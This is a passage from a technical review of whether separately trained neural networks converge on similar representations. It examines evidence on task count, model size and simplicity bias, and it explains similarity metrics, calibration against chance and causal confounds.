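Another of their comparisons is less favourable to the hypothesis. Six models trained on ImageNet's usual thousand categories were no less universal than six models with matching designs trained on a version with about 21,000 categories. If each category counts as a task, as it did for Li and colleagues, a twentyfold increase in tasks, together with more images, had no visible effect. Twelve models are too few to exclude a modest effect, and many of the extra categories may require models to learn little that the first thousand did not.

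Results can also depend on the images used to compare models. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They tested whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest among models trained on labels. Architecture and the amount of training data seemed to matter much less than the training objective.

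Self-supervised models kept the same pattern of similarities from one set of images to the next, but models trained on images with captions were more alike overall. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features help little with images outside those categories. Their comparison could not fully separate the effects of the training objective from those of the data, because only the models trained with captions had used the largest collections of images, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k had used labels.

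Ciernik and colleagues also found that many pairs of models were highly accurate on ImageNet even though their representations had low similarity, as measured by CKA. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers, accurate models were nearly always similar. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues and so allow more ways to succeed. This is some evidence against the view that a broader problem always leaves fewer ways to solve it, but the breadth here is in the test images, not the models' training.

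### What would count against the hypothesis

An experiment could refute the hypothesis that trained networks become more alike as they learn more tasks. A fair test would need tasks that depend on the same structure, networks that learn all of their tasks well, a separate task set for each network, and a constant number of distinct examples. If similarity did not rise with the number of tasks under several measures, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If single-task networks trained on as many distinct examples became equally similar, the variety of the data would explain the similarity better than the number of tasks.

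Huh and colleagues already allow for divergence between networks whose tasks depend on different things, so that would not count against the hypothesis.

Such a test is harder to run on large language models, because next-word prediction isn't divided into a list of tasks, and adding a task usually means adding text. Researchers could give all the models the same documents but train some of them to predict only certain kinds of word, such as names or numbers. The models would then have different numbers of things to learn from the same text.

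## Experiments on model size

Researchers can make a network wider or deeper without changing its task or its data, so size is easier to isolate than the number of tasks. Measuring the similarity between representations is harder, because some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated.

### Wide image classifiers

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with a different width for each group and only the seed varying within a group. They compared pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the activities correlate as strongly as possible. They then averaged these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account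 for more of a layer's activity. Like linear predictivity, this method largely ignores uneven stretching of a representation.

Wider networks were much more alike than narrower ones. Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters (neurons applied at every position in the image) from the final layer at every width, so the number of coordinates doesn't explain the difference. But more accurate networks were also more alike, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance across pairs of networks, so width may have made networks more similar by improving their performance.

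Size alone was not enough to make networks similar. Morcos and colleagues also trained networks of a single size on either the true labels or randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on shuffled labels were. Two networks that had memorized the same shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true ones.

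Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to confirm that wider networks learn more similar representations. They also found that this similarity levels off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

Some of this similarity could arise without any learning. Each entry in a layer's kernel is a sum over neurons, so random differences between neurons average out in a wide layer. Suppose that inputs have 100 independent, equally variable coordinates, and that two linear layers of m neurons each have independent random weights. With many inputs, the CKA between the layers is about m/(m + 101), which is 0.09 for 10 neurons, 0.50 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. CKA rises with width because a wide random layer preserves the layout of its inputs better than a narrow one. Morcos and colleagues similarly mention that if neurons behave like draws from one random process, the CCA distance goes to zero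 as the width grows.

Networks that are very large for their dataset have some representations that other networks don't share. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith varied the width and depth of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When a network was large relative to its dataset, many of its hidden layers became similar to one another, because the same direction accounted for most of the variance in all of them. This "block structure" was unique to each trained network. Other features were similar across random seeds and architectures, particularly between layers at the same relative depth.

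One such direction can sharply lower CKA even if two networks share all their other features, just as the private features can in the city-map networks. The block structure therefore fits Cao and Yamins's expectation that spare capacity lets networks differ. It doesn't refute the capacity hypothesis, because that hypothesis assumes that data grow with the model.

### Language models with different seeds

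Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether the seed matters less in larger language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with five seeds at each size, and examined copies saved throughout training. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models of the same size at 4,662 positions in text held out from training. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

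Agreement between seeds went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, it hardly changed. All the models still gave nearly equal probability to every token.
- From step 16 to step 256, it rose sharply. The models were learning how common each token is, and their predictions mostly ignored the context.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, it fell sharply. The models began to use the context, but networks with different seeds used it differently.
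- After step 2,000, it slowly recovered in the larger models. The recovery began at about the time the models became better at using distant context.

Larger models recovered faster. Agreement among the smallest models mostly levelled off, and they ended training about as far apart as they started.

The models' loss fell throughout training, so they were getting closer to the true distribution of text even while their predictions were diverging from one another. This is compatible with the excess-loss bound, which limits how far apart the predictions of two good models can be but allows two untrained models to agree completely.

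Models with different seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. This fits Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that any unifying effect of broad data is weakest for rare subjects.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. They also saw the last two phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words. They warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the results from those phases.

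The study compared outputs, not representations, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly identical output probabilities can have dissimilar hidden layers. The reconvergence of larger models is therefore good evidence that capacity makes functions converge, but only indirect evidence about representations.

### How size inflates similarity scores

Researchers comparing representations need a score that does not itself depend on model size. Gröger and colleagues identify two ways that raw scores depend on it.

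Greater width can raise CKA even when two representations are unrelated. CKA compares every coordinate of one representation with every coordinate of the other. In a limited sample, even unrelated coordinates correlate slightly by chance, and these small correlations add up. For two unrelated representations made of independent, normally distributed numbers, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of coordinates in each and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, as in Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, this is 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192, which is about the width of the widest models they compared.

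Width also inflates the score when there is a real similarity. For example, if the true CKA, measured on unlimited data, is 0.25 and the variance is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the CKA measured on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.75 for representations with 2,048 coordinates and 0.92 for those with 8,192. Width affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score much less, because that score's chance level depends on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs, not on width.

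The second is the choice of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

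Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by estimating what the whole procedure would produce by chance. For pictures and captions, their calibration works as follows:

1. Calculate the score s as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Pair the pictures with the captions at random, using the same random pairing for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
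3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times, with a new random pairing each time.
4. Sort the real score together with the random ones and take the value at the 95 per cent mark as the threshold, τ. With 200 random pairings, this is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
5. If s is no higher than τ, set the calibrated score to zero. Otherwise, calculate

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ).

A pair of models with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a corrected score of 0.20, and so does a pair with a score of 0.92 and a threshold of 0.90. The second pair looked far more alike only because its chance level was higher. Chance levels also differ between real networks. In a comparison of vision models from the same family on the same 1,024 pictures, the threshold for CKA rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

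They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its alignment with the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
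| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the tendency for agreement to rise with capability mostly vanished for CKA and other global measures but survived for measures of local neighbourhoods. The second row suggests that the choice of layers accounted for part of the original trend, since the correction formula adjusts for width but not for the search over layers. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict under both kinds of measure, so calibration removed mainly the rise with capability.

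The remaining agreement is about which items are neighbours. A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close items showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, but find little evidence that they converge on global geometry. They also compared video models with language models. Neighbourhood agreement again rose with capability, but only when the video model was large. Small video models limited the agreement regardless of the language model.

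Calibration removes only the part of the score that chance would produce. A deeper model also has more distinct layers, one of which may match the other model well, and this advantage remains in the calibrated score.

### Stronger language models

The neighbourhoods in these experiments are fairly broad. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent, which may share little more than a general category. When they searched a million items instead, the ten nearest were much closer matches, and stronger language models no longer shared noticeably more neighbours with a vision model than weaker ones did. The trend returned when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the million, or 10,000 items. Stronger language models therefore seem to match the vision model better on broad categories but not on fine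 distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. They fitted a straight line that predicted alignment from benchmark scores for 19 models from the 2024 study, then used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer models. The vision models were four sizes of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the group's average, and negative for worse predictions.

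| Benchmark | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to next-word prediction but failed on the other four, where models stronger than the best of the original group were no better aligned with DINOv2. Fine-tuning after the main training doesn't explain the failure, because the trend also failed for newer models that had not been fine-tuned. The trend failed on all six benchmarks under calibrated global measures, including CKA.

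The straight line could have a negative R² either because alignment has stopped rising or because it is rising more slowly. But for the global measures, smooth curves fitted without assuming a straight line also flattened out among the newer models.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a direct refutation of the capacity hypothesis. First, benchmark scores measure a model's strength rather than its size, and a newer model can outscore a larger, older one because it had better data or training. Second, the short captions may have limited alignment to a level that the strongest models have already reached. In other experiments, Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions raised alignment, as Huh and colleagues had found earlier.

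### A level of agreement and a trend with size

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) find that models agree more globally than locally, which seems at first to contradict Gröger and colleagues. They compared 16 language models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, on 10,000 web sentences at a time. To compare two models, they rank all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlate the two rankings. To study local structure, they keep these ranks but count only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models.

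The correlation averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.31 when the neighbourhoods contained a fifth of the sentences, and to about 0.10 when they contained only the nearest 50. Part of the drop may be statistical, because nearby pairs differ little in distance, and the same amount of noise therefore changes their order more than that of pairs spread over the full range.

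One finding is about the level of agreement between models at a given size or capability, and the other is about the trend in that agreement as models grow or improve. Suppose that small models score 0.50 globally and 0.05 locally, while large models score 0.50 globally and 0.15 locally. Global agreement is then higher than local agreement at both sizes, but only local agreement rises with size. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction and do not claim that global agreement grows with capability.

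The studies also measured different things. Gröger and colleagues tested whether items had the same neighbours in vision models as in language models, while Wu and Khosla tested whether distances had the same order in different language models.

The capacity hypothesis predicts that models' representations agree more as the models get larger. Today's models can therefore show low agreement and still be compatible with the hypothesis, provided that agreement rises with size. High agreement among them does not support it if small models agree just as much.

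### Support for the capacity hypothesis after calibration

The best remaining evidence on hidden layers comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models. The models were trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain why alignment between the families rose with size. Calibration would hardly change the result. If the chance errors for different texts are roughly independent, searching a thousand pairs of layers would raise the chance level from about 0.01 to only about 0.013, far too little to explain the scores. The larger models also predicted text better and had more layers to search, so the comparison doesn't show how size produced the effect. Like the comparison of pictures and captions, it measured agreement about the nearest 1 per cent of items.

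The stronger claim that larger models approach a common geometry has much less support. If capacity brought models close to an optimum that fixed their representations up to rotation and scale, calibrated CKA should also rise with model size. Between vision and language models it rose little or not at all, but those models have different objectives and may not share an optimum.

A fairer test would compare models of different sizes trained with the same objective on the same data. Morcos and colleagues did this for small image classifiers, using a similarity measure that largely ignores stretching of the representations. None of these studies reports how calibrated CKA changes with size in language models trained on the same text. The Pythia models, which have several seeds at each size, would suit this measurement.

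## Experiments on simplicity bias

Larger Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models were more alike than smaller ones, but the capacity and simplicity bias hypotheses predict this trend equally well. A direct test of simplicity bias would keep size and task fixed, change how strongly training favours simple solutions, and measure whether the networks become more or less alike. The closest existing experiment uses small recurrent networks.

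### Penalizing the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 128 tanh neurons on three tasks from neuroscience:

- In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and reports the running total of the signal that the cue selects.
- In the three-bit flip-flop, three channels carry occasional upward or downward pulses, and the network reports the direction of the latest pulse in each.
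- In MemoryPro, the network sees an angle, which then disappears, and reports it after a delay of variable length.

The 40 networks trained on each task (ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights) all arrived at essentially the same solution. It stores information in fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In the flip-flop task, each of the eight possible outputs has one stable fixed point, and these points are arranged like the corners of a cube. In MemoryPro, the fixed points form a ring, and the position on the ring encodes the angle. In the integration task, they form two lines, one for each cue.

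Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network on the loss

L + 0.05 × S,

where L is the error on the task and S is the linear predictivity from the new network's activity to that of an earlier, ordinary network. A third network received a penalty for predicting either of the first two. Before calculating S, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that both perform the task have to agree on that part.

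The direction of the prediction matters. Suppose the earlier network has two features, each with a variance of 1, and the new network copies both and adds two unrelated features, each with a variance of 9. The best linear map from the earlier network to the new one accounts for only 10 per cent of the new network's variance, and the CKA between them is 0.11. A network could therefore avoid a penalty on either score by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity. A linear map from the new network to the earlier one accounts for 100 per cent of the earlier network's variance, because it can give the extra features zero weight. To lower that score, the new network has to stop encoding the old features linearly.

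The penalized networks still solved the tasks, but under the training conditions they usually performed slightly worse than ordinary networks. Their activity oscillated instead of settling. In MemoryPro, the activity of the first penalized network rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it. In the flip-flop task, the first penalized network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point for each output, but all were unstable. In the integration task, a linear classifier could identify which signal the cue had selected from an ordinary network's activity, but the first penalized network required a nonlinear classifier for similar accuracy.

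Some of the penalized networks performed better than the ordinary ones in conditions that were rare or absent in training. The first penalized MemoryPro network was clearly better when the input was very noisy and the delay took up most of the trial, but clearly worse when the delay was short. The second was never better than the ordinary networks. In the other two tasks, the second penalized network was moderately better at high noise. There was only one network at each stage, so it's hard to say how reliably the penalty produces such gains.

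The experiment shows that other solutions exist and that ordinary training does not find them, whatever the seed and over a wide range of starting scales. This supports defenders of convergence who say that training reaches few of the solutions available to it. Qian and Pehlevan call the ordinary solutions simple because they use a minimal set of low-dimensional structures. But the experiment penalised similarity to an earlier network, and did not strengthen or weaken a preference for short descriptions, low rank, small weights or low frequency. Something other than simplicity could therefore favour fixed points. For example, when the length of a delay is unpredictable, a memory that stays still may be easier to learn.

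### Dynamic collapse

*KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency of recurrent networks to end up with a few low-dimensional structures "dynamic collapse" and offers a mechanism for it. The team trained 500 networks on a version of MemoryPro, with starting weights at scales from 0 to 3. At the higher scales, an untrained network's activity is chaotic. In one such network, 95 per cent of the variance was spread over about 40 dimensions. Training still typically produced a low-dimensional ring of fixed points, although networks with larger starting weights kept more dimensions.

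Gradient descent changes a network's activity only through its weights. Hazelden and colleagues write the effect of one training step on the activity z as

δz = −P K P*(Err).

Err is the error at every moment of every trial. P* carries it backward through time, K turns it into weight changes and their immediate effects on the activity, and P carries those effects forward through time. P acts along many dimensions, but K acts along very few, about seven even at a starting scale of 3. The effective rank of K can't exceed the dimension of the inputs plus the dimension of the activity, so corrections to low-dimensional activity are also low-dimensional.

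This is good evidence that training the weights of such networks produces a bias toward lower rank than the task requires. It is weaker evidence that the bias makes networks alike, since two networks can have equally low rank and keep different features. Larger starting weights raised the rank of K early in training and left more dimensions at the end, but the ring remained. Qian and Pehlevan also found that linear predictivity was only slightly lower between networks that had started at different scales. Over this range, weakening the bias did little to make the networks differ.

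Whether networks collapse onto one solution also depends on the task. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks and found several kinds of solution to each, even among networks with identical settings. One task was to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks remembered the first pulse with approximate fixed points and others with oscillations, so ordinary training can find an oscillating memory without any penalty. Another task was to reproduce the interval between two pulses. Some networks timed both intervals with the same path of activity, and others used separate paths.

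Turner and colleagues condensed each network's dynamics into a graph and found only a few different graphs per task. Networks with different graphs often behaved differently only outside the training range, for instance on longer intervals. If several solutions are about equally simple, a simplicity bias could also have limited the networks to these few, but it would not explain why networks would converge on a single solution.

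### Small weights or low activity

Two reasonable preferences can also select opposite solutions. In Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, a linear recurrent network receives a single number and has to output it after a delay τ. Many networks can do this perfectly. To choose among them, the researchers minimized

total squared activity + λ × total squared weights,

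where the weights are those of the inputs and the recurrent connections.

If λ is large, the best network holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity, and its recurrent weight matrix has rank 1. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution. If λ is small, the best network passes the number through a long sequence of patterns and amplifies it just before the output is due. This keeps activity low during most of the delay but requires large weights and a high-rank weight matrix. Networks of tanh neurons behaved similarly, and their stable fixed points disappeared when λ fell below a critical value.

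In the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, a preference for either small weights or small hidden activity removed irrelevant features. In a recurrent network, the two preferences lead to different solutions. If one network were trained to prefer small weights and another to prefer small activity, they would become less alike as these preferences grew stronger.

The two kinds of solution look about equally simple when measured by the effective dimension of their activity. In the linear networks, the rank of the weights rose as λ fell, but the effective dimension of the activity stayed low throughout because the amplified pattern accounted for most of the variance.

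Robustness to noise adds a third preference. If Eₓ is the total squared activity for an input of 1 and E_q measures how strongly noise in the neurons disturbs the output, then

Eₓ × E_q ≥ τ².

With a delay of 10, a network's noise sensitivity is at least 5 if its activity cost is 20, and at least 50 if its activity cost is 2. Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate preference for low activity matched the recordings better than networks that minimized the weights. Brains may therefore not share the bias of standard training. The study did not measure how similar separately trained networks were, so it is more relevant to what "simple" could mean than to convergence.

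### Changing the bias in feedforward networks

Outside recurrent networks, the clearest result comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which compares pairs of deep linear networks that learn the same function. When the random starting weights were small, the two networks in a pair ended with nearly identical kernels, although their individual neurons responded differently. The kernels differed when the starting weights were large. The kernels match in the first case because small starting weights lead close to the solution with the smallest weights, which fixes the kernel, as in the analysis by Braun and colleagues.

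The two-mode example, with all strengths and variances equal to 1, shows how much the size of the starting weights can matter. Gradient flow preserves each neuron's starting difference between its squared incoming and outgoing weights. If these differences are 3 and −3 in one network and −3 and 3 in the other, the hidden variances end at 3.3 and 0.3 in the first network and 0.3 and 3.3 in the second, and the CKA between the networks is 0.18. If every starting weight is a tenth as large, the differences are only ±0.03 and the CKA is above 0.999. *When Representations Align* (2024) derives the related result that randomness in the final representation vanishes as the starting weights shrink.

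Here a specific kind of simplicity, small weight norm, makes kernels agree. The relation may be less straightforward in nonlinear networks. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) varies how far training moves a network's features from their random starting values. Two networks gave nearly the same outputs when their features hardly moved, and they also agreed strongly when their features moved a great deal. Networks from opposite extremes did not agree with each other. High agreement can therefore arise for different reasons at the two ends of the range.

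The solution that networks share tends to depend on their activation function. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) found that, among networks with one hidden layer, those using tanh arranged inputs by their correct outputs, while those using ReLU kept more of the inputs' own structure. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found a similar divide in recurrent networks. They trained 100 networks of each of six designs and compared the best 50. The networks clustered by design, with tanh networks far from both ReLU and sigmoid networks (sigmoid is an S-shaped function that is never negative).

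The clusters corresponded to different mechanisms. When a cue marked one of two signals as irrelevant, ReLU networks inhibited the neurons that carried that signal. Tanh networks drove those neurons to the flat top of the activation function, where further input has no effect. When the signals were stronger than in training, the irrelevant one began to influence the ReLU networks' decisions. Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 experiment used only tanh networks, so the single solution they found for a similar task may be specific to that activation function.

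Regularizers have mixed effects on how alike networks become. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers at each of nine levels of dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. They correlated the distances between images in one network with those in another and squared the result. In the last convolutional layer, this score averaged 44 per cent without dropout and 64.7 per cent at a dropout rate of 0.6, then fell at higher rates. Moderate dropout drew images of the same class closer together, around class centres that were already arranged similarly across seeds. At a rate of 0.8, the arrangement of the centres also began to differ between seeds. The experiment shows that dropout can make networks more alike, but not that it does so by making their solutions simpler.

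*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures how far image classifiers diverge after a small disturbance during training. Adding weight decay to a ResNet barely changed the resulting differences in CKA, even though weight decay acts directly on weight norm. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had a strong effect in the layer just before the output.

Adversarial training had a larger effect. It discourages the output from changing sharply after small changes to the input, which is close to a preference for low-frequency functions. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether inputs that one network encodes similarly are also encoded similarly by another. Adversarial training raised this agreement substantially, even between different architectures. However, adversarial training also requires the network to classify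 many altered images correctly, and these added constraints could explain the result just as well as a simplicity bias could.

There appears to be no comparable experiment on transformers that strengthens or weakens a simplicity bias and measures the alignment between separately trained models.

### Intrinsic dimension and alignment

For large pretrained vision models, the evidence is correlational. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, measured the number of directions in which a representation varies around a typical image. If the points near an image fill d dimensions evenly, doubling the distance from the image multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The estimate for one image is

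d̂ = [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ log(T_K/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to K − 1. The local intrinsic dimension is the average over all images.

One study compared each model with the one that performed best on ImageNet. It measured alignment by linear predictivity on new images, averaged over both directions. Among ConvNeXt models, a family of convolutional networks, lower local dimension was correlated with higher alignment, and the correlation was statistically significant. It was strongest for small neighbourhoods and weakened as the neighbourhood size K grew. In a mixed set of 51 models from four architectures, the correlation was weaker but still significant.

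In the study by Yu and colleagues, larger models had lower local dimension, with a correlation of −0.76 between dimension and the logarithm of the number of parameters, and they were also better aligned. Models trained on larger datasets showed the same pattern. The study did not change the dimension of any model while holding the rest fixed, so size and data could have caused both the lower dimension and the higher alignment. The alignment score may also contribute to the link between low dimension and high alignment, because a representation that varies in fewer directions can be easier to predict with a linear map.

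Dimension also doesn't explain why models of the same architecture were much more alike than models of different architectures, which was one of the largest differences in the data. Average local dimension did not differ systematically between architectures.

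## How the three causes could be told apart

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether low dimension, size or training data accounted for the better alignment of large vision models. Most comparisons of released models have the same problem, because larger models have usually been trained on more data, cover more tasks and reach a lower loss. They also tend to share an architecture and to be trained on the same web text.

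### Why a correlation with size does not identify a cause

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their effects. For released models, at least four paths connect size with measured alignment:

- size ← developer's budget → more data and more tasks → alignment
- size → lower loss → alignment
- size → stronger simplicity bias → alignment
- size → wider and deeper layers → higher similarity score

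The budget is a confounder, a common cause that would make size and alignment rise together even if size had no effect on alignment. The multitask scaling hypothesis relies on this path, because broader data contain more tasks. The capacity hypothesis corresponds to the path through loss, and the simplicity bias hypothesis includes the path through a stronger bias. The last path raises the score without making the models more alike.

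Suppose each tenfold increase in model size comes with a tenfold increase in data, and alignment rises by 0.10. Either size or data could account for the whole rise. Size could even lower alignment by 0.05 while data raises it by 0.15. Adding more models to the comparison can't separate these cases as long as size and data grow together.

Shared web text adds another complication, because larger datasets drawn from the same pool of text overlap more. If two developers each train on a random tenth of the pool, a tenth of each model's data also appears in the other's. If each uses nine tenths, the overlap is nine tenths. Li and colleagues found that overlap generally raises CKA.

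Architecture is just as hard to isolate. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three language models that read text from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5's encoder, which uses context from both directions. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores did not separate the two groups. According to the paper, architecture and training objective go together with particular kinds of data and tasks, so the difference in CKA has several possible causes.

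Statistical adjustment can help tell the causes apart. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which larger language models seemed to match human brain activity better, but the advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions. Adjusting for the wrong variable, however, can hide a real effect. If larger models become more alike because they reach a lower loss, adjusting for loss removes the effect that the capacity hypothesis predicts.

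### An experiment with 3,400 recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed several of these factors deliberately. Solution degeneracy is variation among networks that were trained on the same task and perform equally well. They trained 50 networks with different seeds in each of 68 conditions, on four tasks:

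- a flip-flop task, in which the network remembers the latest pulse on each of several channels
- delayed discrimination, in which it compares two pulses separated by a delay
- sine wave generation, in which it produces a wave of a requested frequency
- path integration, in which it tracks a position from speed and direction

Training stopped three epochs after a network's mean squared error reached a threshold set for its task, between 0.001 and 0.05. The networks in a comparison therefore had similar final losses, with a standard deviation between about 1 and 18 per cent of the mean. This variation did not follow the trends in similarity, so it is unlikely to explain them.

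The researchers measured differences between networks at three levels. For dynamics, they fitted a matrix to each network that predicts its activity at one time step from its activity at earlier steps. If A and B are the matrices of two networks, the distance between their dynamics is

min over C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weight matrices. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the discrimination task, and calculated how much the networks' errors varied.

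| As this factor increases | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network width | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for high rank or for non-zero weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex mainly by adding independent input and output channels, so that a network had to solve several copies of the task at once. In the discrimination task, lengthening the delay or requiring the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign had the same effects as adding channels. The results support the contravariance principle as a claim about dynamics.

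Harder tasks also increased feature learning, the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from their random starting values. When the researchers increased feature learning without changing the task, the networks' dynamics again became more alike. Some of the effect of task complexity may therefore come from stronger feature learning rather than from a smaller set of solutions.

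Differences in feature learning could also have confounded the comparison of widths, because wider networks normally change their features less. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled the starting weights, outputs and learning rate with width. Without this rescaling, the widest flip-flop networks learned fewer new features and their dynamics became less alike, reversing the usual trend.

The capacity hypothesis doesn't readily explain the effect of width, because the networks stopped at similar losses. If two networks have the same excess loss, the bound on the difference between their outputs is the same at any width. The result also doesn't fit Cao and Yamins's suggestion that networks are most constrained when they are just large enough for their task. The wider networks may have had a stronger simplicity bias, or random differences between neurons may have averaged out.

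The evidence about weights is less convincing. To compare networks of different widths, the researchers divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. But if the typical weight stays the same size, the distance between unrelated random matrices grows only with the square root of that number, so doubling the width would halve the reported figure. Under the rescaling method, typical starting weights grow with width, but the figure would still fall by about 30 per cent. A penalty that drives weights to zero also brings two weight matrices closer together almost by definition.

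The most important result for representational convergence is in an appendix, where Huang and colleagues compared the networks' activity vectors using SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first discards directions with little variance. As the four factors changed, the SVCCA distances between networks did not consistently follow the pattern found for dynamics. The researchers explain that recurrent networks compute through changes in activity over time, which SVCCA ignores because it treats each moment as a separate sample. They expect SVCCA to be more useful for feedforward networks. Still, all three hypotheses concern representations, and this experiment supports them only for dynamics.

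The researchers also varied the factors separately, so the results don't show whether the effect of one depends on the level of another.

### A regression on released models

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, studied released models instead. They compared all 435 pairs of 30 representations. These came from 24 models, because the six models trained on images with text each provide one representation for images and one for text. They tried to predict each pair's alignment from ten properties of the models, coded as 15 features. The features included the pair's smaller and larger values for number of parameters, depth, width, amount of training text, number of training images and year of release. Three more recorded whether the pair compared text with text, images with images, or text with images.

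Alignment tended to be higher when the less-trained model in a pair had seen more text or images, and when the older of the two was more recent. It was also higher for pairs of text representations and lower for pairs that combined text with images. The pattern was similar across several similarity measures and three collections of captioned images. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data have less noise in their representations.

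Many of the features are correlated, so the researchers used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. This makes the coefficients more stable but does not identify causes. If size and depth were perfectly correlated and only size mattered, ridge regression would attribute half the effect to each.

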